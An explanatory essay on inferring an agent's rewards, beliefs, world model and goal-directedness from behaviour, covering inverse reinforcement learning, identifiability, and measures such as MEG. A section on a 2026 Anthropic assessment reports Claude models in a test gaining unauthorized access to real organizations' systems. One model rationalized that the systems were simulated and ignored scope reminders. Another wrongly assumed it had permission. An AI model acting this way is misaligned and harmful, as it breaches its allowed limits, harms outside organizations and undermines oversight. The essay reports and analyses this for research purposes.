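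π(*a*|*s*) = exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*)) / Σ_b exp(*Q*(*s*, *b*)), with *Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + β · E[ log Σ_b exp(*Q*(*s*′, *b*)) ].

*Q* is the value of taking action *a* now and following the policy afterwards. The first formula is the one Helzner fitted to language models, with κ = 1 and long-run value in place of expected utility.

### Different rewards behind the same policy

In this example, a robot is either at home or at work, and at each step it can stay or go to the other place. The discount factor is 0.9. The table gives two possible rewards.

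| Situation and action | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| At home, stay | 0 | 0 |
| At home, go to work | −1 | 8 |
| At work, stay | 1 | 0 |
| At work, go home | −1 | −11 |

With the first reward, the robot gains 1 for each step it spends working and loses 1 for each journey. With the second, it gains nothing for working, but gains 8 for setting off for work and loses 11 for leaving work. Both rewards produce the same policy, in which the robot sets off for work 59 per cent of the time when at home and stays 97 per cent of the time when at work.

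To get the second reward from the first, we choose a number Φ(*s*) for each situation, called a state potential, and set

*r̃*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + Φ(*s*) − β · E[Φ(*s*′)].

Here Φ is 0 at home and −10 at work. At each step, the agent gains the potential of its current situation and loses the discounted potential of the next one, which it regains a step later. Over time, these gains and losses cancel, leaving only the potential of the starting situation, which the agent can't affect. Each *Q*(*s*, *a*) changes by Φ(*s*) for every action *a*, so the policy stays the same.

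Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved in 2002 that if an observer knows the dynamics, the discount factor and the noise model, two rewards give the same policy if and only if they differ by a state potential in this way. We can see why by counting. The robot's policy contains two independent numbers, the probability of leaving home and the probability of leaving work. The observer needs four rewards, so two numbers remain free, one for each situation. The observer can estimate the two probabilities more precisely by watching the robot for longer, but two numbers still remain free.

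An observer who knows the reward for one action in every situation can infer the rest. In John Rust's 1987 model of bus maintenance, the known action is replacing the engine. For our robot, if the observer knows that staying at home has a reward of 0, Φ must be 0 at home. If they also know that the journey home has a reward of −1, Φ must be 0 at work too. Kang calls fixing these rewards a normalization, because the observer can fit the policy whatever values they assume. But a wrong assumption leads to the wrong reward. An observer who thought that the journey home had a reward of −11 would recover the second column.

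Some methods instead assume that the reward depends only on the situation. With this robot's dynamics, that assumption would leave only a constant undetermined, but it is false here because journeys lower the reward. Kang shows that adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a well-known method, recovers the reward only if this assumption holds, the dynamics are deterministic, and several other conditions are met.

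### When the ambiguity matters

If the dynamics never change, it doesn't matter which column the observer recovers, because the best policy is the same for both. But suppose someone locks the entrance to the workplace, so a robot that leaves home ends up back there. The robot should then stop trying under the first reward, where each attempt gives a reward of −1, but keep trying forever under the second, where each attempt gives a reward of 8. If someone locks the exit instead, the robot should still go to work and stay there under both rewards.

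Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure how much such disagreements could matter. For every reward that fits the data, they calculate how much a given policy would lose under the new dynamics, compared with the best policy for that reward. They then choose the policy whose largest loss is smallest, which is the minimax regret rule applied to rewards instead of states. If even this policy's largest loss is too big, the observer needs more data or has to accept a weaker guarantee.

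Suppose the robot's reward must be one of the two in the table. With the exit locked, some policy loses nothing under either reward. With the entrance locked, never trying loses 80 in total if the second reward is correct, and always trying loses 10 if the first is. Trying eight times out of nine minimises the worst-case loss, which is about 8.9 under either reward. According to Lazzati and Metelli, most existing methods pick one of the fitting rewards arbitrarily and plan as if it were correct. They also show that the reward with the smallest worst-case error may not itself fit the data.

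The observer can also use the locked entrance as a test. If the robot knows about the lock, both of its actions at home lead to the same place, so only the immediate rewards affect its choice. It would try the entrance 27 per cent of the time under the first reward and more than 99.9 per cent of the time under the second. After this test, only a constant added to every reward remains undetermined, and it doesn't affect any choice in the model.

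Collecting such data is expensive if the agent is a human expert, so it helps to choose the dynamics well. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) first cycle through the available dynamics to get a reliable estimate of the reward, then choose the dynamics that should most reduce the remaining uncertainty. They prove a guarantee on how well the inferred reward transfers to any dynamics, and this guarantee improves with more data at a rate that doesn't depend on how many dynamics are available. In their experiments, the method needed significantly fewer demonstrations.

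### Agents that plan for the worst case

All of this assumes the agent averages over known dynamics. A maxmin agent instead has a set of probability distributions over what happens next. From 2017, Anirudha Majumdar, Sumeet Singh and colleagues developed risk-sensitive inverse reinforcement learning for such agents. Their model scores an action by its highest expected cost over that set, which is the maxmin rule with costs as negative utilities. Their algorithm starts with a set that is too large and shrinks it as it observes more choices.

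The inference requires a known reward. Suppose the entrance is locked on some days, the robot can make one attempt a day, and each attempt reduces its reward by 1. We vary the reward for getting in and find that the robot starts trying when this reward reaches 5. The lowest probability the robot gives to the entrance being open is therefore 1/5. Another observer might not know the size of the reduction, but know that the entrance is open on 90 per cent of days and assume that the robot uses this frequency to calculate its expected reward. They would infer that each attempt reduces the reward by 4.5, and so mistake the robot's pessimism for a dislike of journeys.

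Majumdar, Singh and colleagues tested the approach on ten people in a simulated driving game. The approach described their driving better than a model that assumes drivers minimize average cost, especially when a collision was possible. A wide set could reflect either a driver's beliefs or their caution, as with Ellsberg's urn.

### Recovering a world model from competence

An observer who knows an agent's goals can try to recover the actual dynamics of its environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) do this in *General agents contain world models* without any rationality axioms, assuming only that the agent is competent. For every goal with up to *n* sub-goals in sequence, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best chance any policy could have, where δ is the agent's failure rate. These goals include either-or goals, which the agent can meet in more than one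 way. The environment must have finitely many situations and fixed dynamics, the agent must be able to observe it fully, and every situation must be reachable from every other.

Suppose we want to know how likely a robot arm is to pick up a cup when it closes its gripper. We ask the agent that controls the arm to make 100 attempts and aim for either at most *r* successes or more than *r*. It can't aim for both, and its actions show which it chose. Then we repeat the request with other values of *r*.

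If the true probability is 0.7, the median number of successes is 70. A perfect agent aims for "more than *r*" when *r* is below 70 and "at most *r*" when it is 70 or higher, so we can infer the probability from where it switches. An agent with a failure rate of 0.2 must switch at 69, 70 or 71, because switching anywhere else would mean choosing an option less than 80 per cent as likely to succeed as the better one. The threshold *r* plays a similar role to Anscombe and Aumann's roulette wheel.

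Richens and colleagues prove that for any transition with true probability *P*, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With *P* = 0.5, *n* = 101 and δ = 0.2, the bound is √(0.5/80), or about 0.08. Even an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 must have an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals. With the same *P* and *n* = 1,001, the bound for that agent is 0.07. The bound is conservative because it has to hold for any failure rate below 1. When δ is small and *n* is large, the error shrinks roughly as δ/√*n* plus a term in 1/*n*.

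The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. With *P* = 0.01, *n* = 101 and δ = 0.2, the bound is about 0.016, so we can't distinguish an accident that happens once in a hundred attempts from one that never happens. An agent can meet the competence assumption without having learned about such accidents.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their algorithm in a randomly generated environment with 20 situations and 5 actions. Agents trained on more experience could handle longer goals, but every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them. Even so, the algorithm recovered the dynamics with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This suggests that good average performance may be enough to recover the dynamics, at least in small environments.

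The result fails for myopic agents, whose goals concern only what happens immediately after their first action. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. Its best choice is the same whether two actions succeed with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that one cannot infer anything about the transition probabilities from even a perfect myopic agent's policy. They point out that representation theorems usually deal with myopic choices.

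Savage's theorem and that of Richens and colleagues also recover different things. Savage's recovers the beliefs that a system acts as if it had, which may be wrong. An observer might even fit beliefs and a utility function to an agent that picks every action at random. Richens and colleagues recover the true dynamics because they assume the agent is competent, which it wouldn't be if its beliefs were badly wrong. If we assume instead that the agent succeeds according to its own world model, the same procedure recovers that model. Under either assumption, the theorem shows only that the agent's policy contains this information, not that the agent uses a model to plan.

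### Beliefs about causes

An agent might also need to know what would happen if someone interfered with its environment. For example, smoke is evidence of fire, but turning on a smoke machine doesn't start a fire. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt about recovering this kind of causal knowledge. In Levine's example, an agent chooses between two treatments, and a hidden factor determines which one works. The observer sets the factor to 1 with probability α and finds the value of α at which the agent switches treatments. At that value, the two treatments have equal expected utility, which gives an equation for the agent's estimates of their effects.

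The observer can recover an approximate causal model of everything that affects the agent's utility by repeating this for many interventions. The theorem assumes that the agent responds well to every intervention and that the observer knows the agent's utility. It also assumes that the observer can learn the agent's exact action probabilities as often as they like. How many experiments they would need if each one showed only one action is an open problem.

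Joseph Halpern and Evan Piermont (2024) assumed that the agent satisfies certain axioms rather than that it is competent. According to *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025), Halpern and Piermont's work suggests that a causal world model can describe any AI system whose behaviour satisfies certain rationality axioms. As with Savage's theorem, the world model may be inaccurate.

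### Predicting an agent in a new environment

Observers often see an agent in only one environment and want to predict what it will do in another. Bellot and colleagues study how far this is possible under generous assumptions: the agent maximizes expected utility, the observer knows its utility, and the agent's beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the original environment.

In the main example, an AI system chooses between treatments A and B to cure as many patients as possible. It learns the exact results of both treatments, including how they vary with the patient's blood pressure, which is at level 0 or 1. The observer knows all this too. The system then has to treat patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at level 1. Here are the cure rates in two causal models that both fit the original results perfectly.

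| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Original patients, both models | 40% | 60% |
| Blood pressure fixed at level 1, first model | 20% | 80% |
| Blood pressure fixed at level 1, second model | 80% | 40% |

A system with the first model would choose B for the new patients, and one with the second would choose A. The observer can't tell which model the system has, because both lead to the same behaviour with the original patients.

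The models can disagree this much because only 40 per cent of the original patients had level 1 naturally. A cured half of these patients, or 20 per cent of the total, and B cured all of them, or 40 per cent of the total. The other 60 per cent never had level 1, so the data don't show how they would respond if they did. A's cure rate for the new patients could therefore be anything from 20 to 80 per cent, and B's anything from 40 to 100.

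Bellot and colleagues' first theorem turns this reasoning into an exact test. In the simplest case, the observer can rule out a decision *d*\* if and only if there is another decision *d* with

*P_d*(cured and level 1) > *P_d*\*(cured and level 1) + 1 − *P_d*\*(level 1).

The left side is the worst *d* could do in the new environment, and the right side is the best *d*\* could do. Here 0.4 isn't greater than 0.8, so the observer can't rule out A, and 0.2 isn't greater than 1, so they can't rule out B. But suppose 90 per cent of the original patients had been at level 1, and the share of all patients who were both at level 1 and cured was 60 per cent under B and 30 per cent under A. B's worst case would then be 60 per cent and A's best case 40 per cent, so the system would have to choose B. Observing the system in more environments also narrows the ranges.

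If the system learns that something about blood pressure has changed but not what, the observer can't rule out any decision. Knowing some facts about the new patients helps, but not always enough to rule out a decision. In one version of the example, the observer knows that 90 per cent of the new patients will be at level 1 but still can't rule out either treatment.

The system might also have learned to pursue something slightly different from the cure rate. Suppose we know only that at least 90 per cent of cured patients count as successes on the system's own measure. The limit on how much the system could favour A over B, on a scale from 0 to 1, then rises from 0.4 in the original analysis to 0.64. If we know nothing about how the two measures are related, the limit is 1, the top of the scale.

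Some of an agent's beliefs can't be inferred from its behaviour, however much data the observer has from the original environment. Bellot and colleagues call a decision fair if its expected result would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. They prove that any behaviour is compatible with the agent believing its decisions are fair in this sense, and also with it believing they are very unfair. Behaviour does limit what an agent could believe about harm. If all we know is that treatment A cures 40 per cent of patients and treatment B cures 60 per cent, an agent that chooses B could believe that anywhere from 0 to 40 per cent of patients would be cured by A but not by B.

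### When reward, beliefs and decision rule are all unknown

Each of these methods infers one part of the agent by treating others as known. Suppose we know nothing about a robot's design and see it try a locked door again and again. It may get a reward for trying, or it may expect the door to open. It may even want to stay at home but be very bad at pursuing that goal.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how serious this problem is. They treat a policy as the product of a reward and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into actions, including any biases and mistakes. If we know nothing about the planner, every possible reward fits every policy. For example, these pairs all fit:

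- a planner that produces the observed policy whatever the reward is, together with a reward of zero everywhere
- a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, together with a reward of 1 for doing what the policy does and 0 for doing anything else
- a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, together with the negative of that reward.

We can't identify the correct reward just by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Any pair that fits the policy must contain enough information to generate it, and the pairs above contain little else, so they are close to the shortest possible. We can also reverse both the reward and the planner's response to it in any plausible explanation of someone's behaviour. This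 makes the program only slightly longer, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation most people would consider reasonable is longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. The simplicity results also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the correct explanation is a single character.

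We can still predict the agent if we know its whole policy, because all the explanations give the same policy. But the choice of explanation matters if we want to help the agent get what it wants. An assistant that inferred the reversed reward would work against the person it was meant to help. Watching the person in more environments wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the reversed explanation fits there too. The locked entrance distinguished the robot's two rewards only because we knew how the robot turned rewards into actions.

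Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to value or what counts as roughly rational, which observation alone can't provide. People can usually work out what others want, so they must share some assumptions of this kind. Representation theorems rely on one too. They treat the option a system chooses as the one it prefers, so a system that always picks the act with the lowest −*V*(*f*) counts as maximizing *V*(*f*).

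### Belief in a simulation or disregard for harm

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, shows the same problem in practice. It covers tests in which the instructions told Anthropic's Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. But a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems.

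In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. If it believed this, we can infer little from its actions about how it weighs real harm. If it suspected that the systems were real, its actions suggest that it gave harm little weight compared with finishing its task. An observer who saw only the actions couldn't tell which was true.

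In July, Anthropic accepted the first explanation, largely because of what the model wrote. Anthropic now says it shouldn't have drawn such a strong conclusion from those statements. It thinks the model reasoned in a biased way, interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and acted recklessly, continuing its task even when this could cause harm.

To test the explanations, the investigators edited the evidence in the record of the incident and reran the model from that point. At one key step, they added signs that the systems were real. The model then said the systems might be real in about 88 per cent of runs, up from about 11 per cent, but it still acted outside its intended environment in about 45 per cent of runs, as before. Its stated belief therefore doesn't seem to have driven its actions.

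Yet the model did take some account of whether the systems were real. When an added line told it outright that it was dealing with a live system on the public internet, it never continued with its original method, although in 22 per cent of runs it looked for a simulated way to carry out the same plan. An agent might behave like this if it gives harm some weight but goes ahead unless it is certain the systems are real, or if it cares more about harm but talks itself out of inconvenient evidence. Separate copies of the model, shown each piece of evidence on its own, judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems, while the model did so for only about 1 per cent in the reasoning it wrote during the incident. This supports the second explanation.

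Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, took similar actions for a different reason. It recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When the investigators added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. It seems to have wrongly believed that it had permission, though it was also reckless not to check.

The models' behaviour also depended on how they turned beliefs and goals into actions. When investigators reminded Mythos 5 to interact only with the systems named in its task, it stopped in 90 per cent of runs if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40 per cent if it had taken three more turns since the reminder. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model's own recent activity outweighs the instruction. An observer who assumed a fixed decision rule would have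 to attribute the difference to a change in the model's beliefs or goals.

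## What the axioms can say about goal-directedness

Methods for inferring a system's reward assume that it has one, but some systems may have no goals. Checking the expected-utility axioms does not settle whether a system has any. A system can satisfy the axioms without pursuing anything, and a maxmin agent violates them while pursuing a single fixed objective.

### Any behaviour maximizes some utility

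Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that every policy maximizes some utility function. Like one of Armstrong and Mindermann's rewards, Shah's function gives 1 util for doing what the policy does and 0 for anything else. It applies to whole histories, meaning everything the system has observed and done so far.

There is such a function for a robot that only twitches, for an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A", and for one that follows a list of actions generated at random in advance. Shah sees no particular way to exploit these systems, so exploitation arguments don't show that an intelligent system must have goals. A system could even predict the world accurately without ever using its predictions to choose an action.

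Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms still rule out some behaviour, because most of them are about lotteries. If each action leads to one known history, the axioms require only a transitive ranking, and we can always get one by placing the history the system chose above the others. How much the axioms rule out therefore depends on which outcomes the observer distinguishes.

For example, suppose a device can either heat or cool a room each hour. On cold days, heating brings the room to 20°C and cooling brings it to 10°C. On hot days, heating brings it to 30°C and cooling brings it to 20°C. The table shows whether some utility function fits each device's choices over a year, assuming every choice reflects a strict preference.

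| Device | Outcome is the temperature | Temperature and hour of the day | Temperature, hour and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat: heats on cold days, cools on hot days | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Timer: heats in even hours, cools in odd hours | No | Yes | Yes |
| Random list: a stored random action for every hour of the year | No | No | Yes |

On a cold day, the timer chooses 20°C over 10°C at eight o'clock and 10°C over 20°C at nine. These choices contradict each other if only the temperature matters, but not if "20°C at eight" and "20°C at nine" are different outcomes. If we label every outcome with its date and time, nothing the timer does could count as inconsistent.

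Coarse outcomes don't exclude every trivial case. A heater that is stuck on also passes the test in the first column, because its behaviour fits the goal of making the room as hot as possible. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, similarly note that we can describe a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C as having that goal. They argue that we can judge whether a system is an agent only relative to a frame, which includes where we draw the system's boundary and what we count as meaningfully pursuing a goal.

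Describing outcomes more finely can also hide ambiguity aversion. Suppose we treat a prize won at known odds and the same prize won at unknown odds as different outcomes, with utilities of 1 and 0.9. A bettor at Ellsberg's urn who gives each colour a probability of 1/3 then values a bet on red at 0.33 and a bet on black at 0.30. The same bettor values "black or yellow" at 0.67 and "red or yellow" at 0.60. The usual choices, red over black and "black or yellow" over "red or yellow", now maximize expected utility.

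### Restricting or penalizing utility functions

One reply is to restrict what the utility can depend on. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, suggest leaving out the system's own actions and using only variables such as where a robot ends up. This excludes Shah's *U*, which depends only on whether the system takes the action it would take anyway.

Another reply is to penalize complicated utility functions. In Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, an observer compares two kinds of description. A "device" description maps inputs directly to outputs. An "agent" description gives a goal and a planner, which picks the best action for that goal with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. If both kinds are equally likely at the start, then

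P(agent | behaviour) = *M*_g / (*M*_g + *M*_d),

where *M*_g is the probability of the observed actions averaged over the agent descriptions, and *M*_d is the same average over the device descriptions. We can penalize complexity by halving a description's weight for each extra bit of length. Xu and Rivera's *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) discusses weighting utility functions by length in the same way.

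A thermostat is a borderline case of goal-directedness, because "heat if the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the target" are about equally short. But a network that plays Go well is much easier to describe by its goal of winning than by its many weights.

Orseau and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated object moving through a grid with four coloured balloons. When the object went straight to a balloon, the odds were about 900 to 1 that it was an agent. When it circled for 25 steps or followed the walls, the formula strongly favoured a device. The formula still favoured an agent when the object took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. When the object headed for one balloon and then turned to another, the formula favoured an agent if the observer's model let agents change goals, and a device if it didn't. The result therefore depends on which kinds of agent the observer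 allows for.

Penalizing descriptions by length alone isn't ideal, because a device description can contain a general planning program, so describing an agent as a device adds at most a fixed number of bits. Penalizing computation time as well creates the opposite problem. The penalty doesn't count the planning in agent descriptions, so everything may start to look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating with a heavier penalty on utility functions.

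### What selection would leave

A different approach is to ask which systems would survive a process such as evolution, market competition or machine-learning training. Selection theorems derive what the survivors' goals or world models must be like in some broad class of environments. An exploitation argument can become a selection theorem if we add the assumption that the process removes systems that lose some resource, such as money, for no gain. This assumption goes beyond the axioms, which a twitching robot satisfies by perfectly maximizing Shah's *U*, even though it would never earn any money.

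The Kelly criterion, a rule for sizing bets, is an example. Suppose bettors can repeatedly stake part of their wealth at even odds on an event with a 60 per cent chance. Staking everything maximizes expected wealth, but one loss leaves the bettor with nothing. Staking 20 per cent each time makes wealth grow fastest in the long run, by about 2 per cent per bet, and also maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth. After enough bets, bettors who do this will almost certainly be richer than those who always stake some other share. But the logarithm comes from the way wealth compounds, so we can infer little from it about what these bettors want the money for.

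Many existing arguments also assume the agent has no memory, so they don't apply to a bettor who remembers an original plan and keeps to it. Selection can even favour ambiguity aversion. If an opponent fills the urn after learning which bet an agent will make, the agent wins only as often as the worst composition allows, so the maxmin rule does best.

### A fixed objective that fails a single-prior test

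A violation of the expected-utility axioms is not evidence that a system lacks goals. Take the maxmin bettor at Ellsberg's urn, whose priors all give red a probability of 1/3 and give black anything from 1/6 to 1/2. This bettor wants the prize equally whichever colour comes up. They always choose the wheel with the better odds, and they will pay for information about the urn if it helps them win. They differ from an expected-utility maximizer only in the form of their beliefs.

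An observer who assumes a single prior will get this bettor's beliefs wrong, and the error depends on which bets they measure. All of the bettor's priors give red a probability of 1/3. The bettor values bets on black, red and yellow at 1/6, 1/3 and 1/6, and rescaling these values to add up to 1 gives red a probability of 1/2. The bettor values "red or black" and "red or yellow" at 1/2 each, and "black or yellow" at 2/3. Subtracting each of these values from 1 to get a figure for the remaining colour, then rescaling, gives red a probability of 1/4.

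The observer could instead assume an even split between black and yellow and explain the discrepancy by the bettor's utility. If winning on black or yellow is worth half as much as winning on red, expected utility gives the right value for five of the six bets, but it gives 1/3 instead of 2/3 for "black or yellow". An observer who left out that bet would fit the other five perfectly and wrongly conclude that the bettor cares less about winning on some colours. To check, we can tell the bettor that exactly 30 balls are black. A maxmin bettor will now value the bet on black at 1/3, while someone who really cared half as much about winning on black would still value it at 1/6.

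Allowing sets of priors avoids these mistakes, but the larger class of models also fits more behaviour. We can measure this trade-off with Orseau and colleagues' formulas. Suppose we ask a system to choose between red and black ten times, and between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow" ten times, and its answer to each question never changes. The device descriptions are rules that give a separate probability for each question, and the agent descriptions all treat the system as having the goal of winning.

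| Answers | Planner with one prior | Equal weight on that planner and a maxmin planner |
|---|---|---|
| Red, and "red or yellow" | Agent, 5.8 to 1 | Agent, 2.9 to 1 |
| Red, and "black or yellow" (the usual choices) | Device, 32,000 to 1 | Agent, 2.9 to 1 |
| Black, and "red or yellow" | Device, 32,000 to 1 | Agent, 2.9 to 1 |

With one prior, a planner that tries to win can match only half of the usual answers, so the formula classifies the bettor as a device. Adding a maxmin planner corrects this and lowers the expected-utility maximizer's odds by only a factor of two. But the odds are now 2.9 to 1 for every system that gives fixed answers, whatever they are, so two questions can't show that any of these systems has a goal. Even the people in the last row, who prefer the ambiguous bets, fit the maxmin planner, because the formula also allows a planner that always picks the worse option.

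More varied questions can help distinguish an agent from a device. Suppose we ask ten different questions twice each, and a maxmin planner with one fixed prior set predicts all 20 answers. A device description needs a separate rule for each question, so the odds in favour of an agent rise to about 1,400 to 1. If a system gives arbitrary fixed answers that match each planner half the time, the odds are about 66 to 1 that it is a device. The flexible maxmin model provides good evidence of an objective only if the same utility and prior set keep predicting choices in new bets, because an observer who fits a new prior set to each bet learns almost nothing.

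### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues measure how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a given utility than by guessing at random. For one decision with *n* possible actions, their measure, called MEG, is

MEG = max over β of E[ log π_β(*a*|*s*) − log(1/*n*) ], with π_β(*a*|*s*) proportional to exp(β · EU(*a*|*s*)).

Here *s* is what the system observes, EU is the expected utility of each action, and the average is over the system's actual behaviour. The number β measures how reliably the system picks better actions, as κ does in Helzner's experiment. If the utility is unknown, we take the highest score over a class of utility functions.

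In the paper's example, a mouse sees whether cheese is to its left or its right and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best value of β predicts this behaviour with an average log probability of −0.50, while guessing gives −0.69, so the MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, the maximum for two actions, and so does a mouse that always moves away, because β can be negative.

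As MacDermott and colleagues made a good policy more random in a small grid world with a cliff, the scores fell towards zero. The scores also fell as the target region grew, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. But when the utility was unknown, the score stayed high as the target grew, since the policy always went to the nearest part of the target, which also fitted a narrower goal.

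MEG assumes that a system maximises expected utility under one probability model, with some random error. The table shows how MEG scores three systems that face Ellsberg's two questions equally often.

| What the utility can depend on | Expected-utility maximizer with P(black) = 1/4 | Bettor who makes the usual choices | Random chooser |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prize | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| The prize and the colour drawn | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
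| The prize and whether the odds were known | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| The system's own choice | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

In the first two rows, anything that makes red better than black also makes "red or yellow" better than "black or yellow" by the same amount. Raising β improves the prediction for one question and worsens it equally for the other, so the best β is zero. A careful, consistent bettor therefore gets the same score as someone tossing a coin. In the third row, the bettor gets the maximum score for preferring known odds, although they have no such preference. In the last row, any system with fixed answers gets the maximum score. For the same reason, MacDermott and colleagues think it would not be very insightful to measure a language model's goal-directedness with respect to its own text.

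"Measuring Goal-Directedness" treats MEG as a measure of the evidence of goal-directedness that certain variables provide, so a score of zero needn't mean that a system has no goals. Replacing expected utility in the formula with the maxmin value would raise the bettor's score in the first row to 0.69. The observer would then have to choose the set of priors using some of the bets and calculate the score from others.

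### Performance relative to capability

Poor performance can come from lack of ability as well as lack of effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two with the ratio

GD = (actual return − random return) / (best return with the system's abilities − random return),

where each return is an expected value.

In one task, a language model has to choose two blocks that make the tallest tower. It can measure the blocks as often as it likes, but the measurements are noisy. With five blocks between 5 and 10 cm high, towers of two random blocks average 15 cm. Suppose a model measures single blocks well enough to build towers averaging 17.2 cm, but its towers average only 16.1 cm. Its score is its actual gain over random choice divided by the gain its measuring ability would allow, which is 1.1/2.2, or 0.5.

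Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025, all of them now superseded. Most didn't fully use their abilities, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but moved on after measuring each one once. The models' ranking was similar across four tasks, and telling one of them to "really go for it" helped only a little. The test covers only the goal in the prompt, so a model might score badly because it is pursuing another goal well, such as keeping its answers short.

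The ratio uses expected return under the tester's probabilities as its standard, without assuming that the system itself maximizes expected utility. Suppose the tester fills Ellsberg's urn so that black has a probability of 1/4, and asks the two questions equally often. A bettor who makes the usual choices wins a third of the time on one question and two thirds on the other, or half the time overall. Random choices also win half the time, so the bettor scores 0. If the urn has an even split, the best possible return is also one half, so the ratio is 0/0.

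The tester could instead use the lowest expected return over the bettor's set of priors. The bettor then scores 1, but only if the tester scores each question separately. If the tester scores both questions together, choosing at random wins half the time under every prior, and no strategy can guarantee a higher return. The two questions hedge each other, as they do when an experimenter pays out on one randomly selected choice.

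### Looking inside the model

An agent can also perform badly because its beliefs about the world are wrong. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by examining a model's internal activity as well as its behaviour. The model, GPT-OSS-20B, had to reach a goal square in a grid that the prompt showed in full.

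The model made more mistakes in larger grids and in grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. It picked up a useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key.

Arghal and colleagues then trained a small network, called a probe, to predict the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. The resulting map was blurry but usually placed the model and the goal near their true positions. On average, 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were optimal on this map. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid, 57.9 per cent were optimal on the map, which suggests that the model was often heading for where its internal map placed the goal.

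That second figure needs a baseline, because two of the four possible moves in an open grid often lead towards the goal, so even a random map would make some mistakes look sensible. Arghal and colleagues got a better fit by allowing several candidate positions for the model and the goal, but this makes it easier for a move to count as optimal. Changing the model's activity at a single layer didn't reliably change its moves, so we can't tell whether the model uses the information that the probe finds.

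The behavioural test compares the model with an agent that takes the shortest path on a known map. An ambiguity-averse agent would do as well as an expected-utility maximizer, because nothing about the grid is ambiguous. The decoded maps, however, could make an ambiguity-averse agent look wrong. Suppose an agent thinks that the goal is either three steps to the left or five steps to the right. If it minimizes the longest distance it might have left, it moves one step right, so the goal is four steps away in either case. If the probe reports only the likelier position, on the left, that move looks like a mistake.

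A newer kind of test uses a written scale instead of a formula. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes one by Chiappetta and Mahari that scores how stable a system's goal is. Systems that only react are at the lowest level, followed by systems that can restate a goal but are easily redirected. The scale doesn't assume a single prior. But it also measures whether actions are consistent over time, so a maxmin bettor who swaps tickets after learning that the ball isn't yellow might score lower, even though they wanted the same prize throughout.

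### Whether goal-directedness can be measured objectively

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. One of their reasons is that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or to stop being hungry, and we can always add another condition to the goal. They also argue that single-agent models fail when agents respond to each other. If one mouse sees another walk away from the cheese, it has to work out whether the other mouse is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and these calculations quickly become intractable.

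They also don't expect to find goals by looking inside a system, because different mechanisms can implement the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and their classifiers did no better than chance at identifying a network's task from its weights. In their view, a measurement of goal-directedness describes how well a model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

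The urn example supports part of this argument. The same bettor scored 0 or 0.69 on MEG depending on which outcomes the utility could distinguish, and looked like an agent or a device depending on which planners we allowed. But this doesn't show that every choice of outcomes and planner is equally good. Abel and colleagues suggest that observers could choose between frames by how well each frame predicts or explains a system's behaviour. For example, to find out whether a mouse is looking for cheese or for something yellow, we can offer it white cheese and a yellow sponge and see which it chooses.

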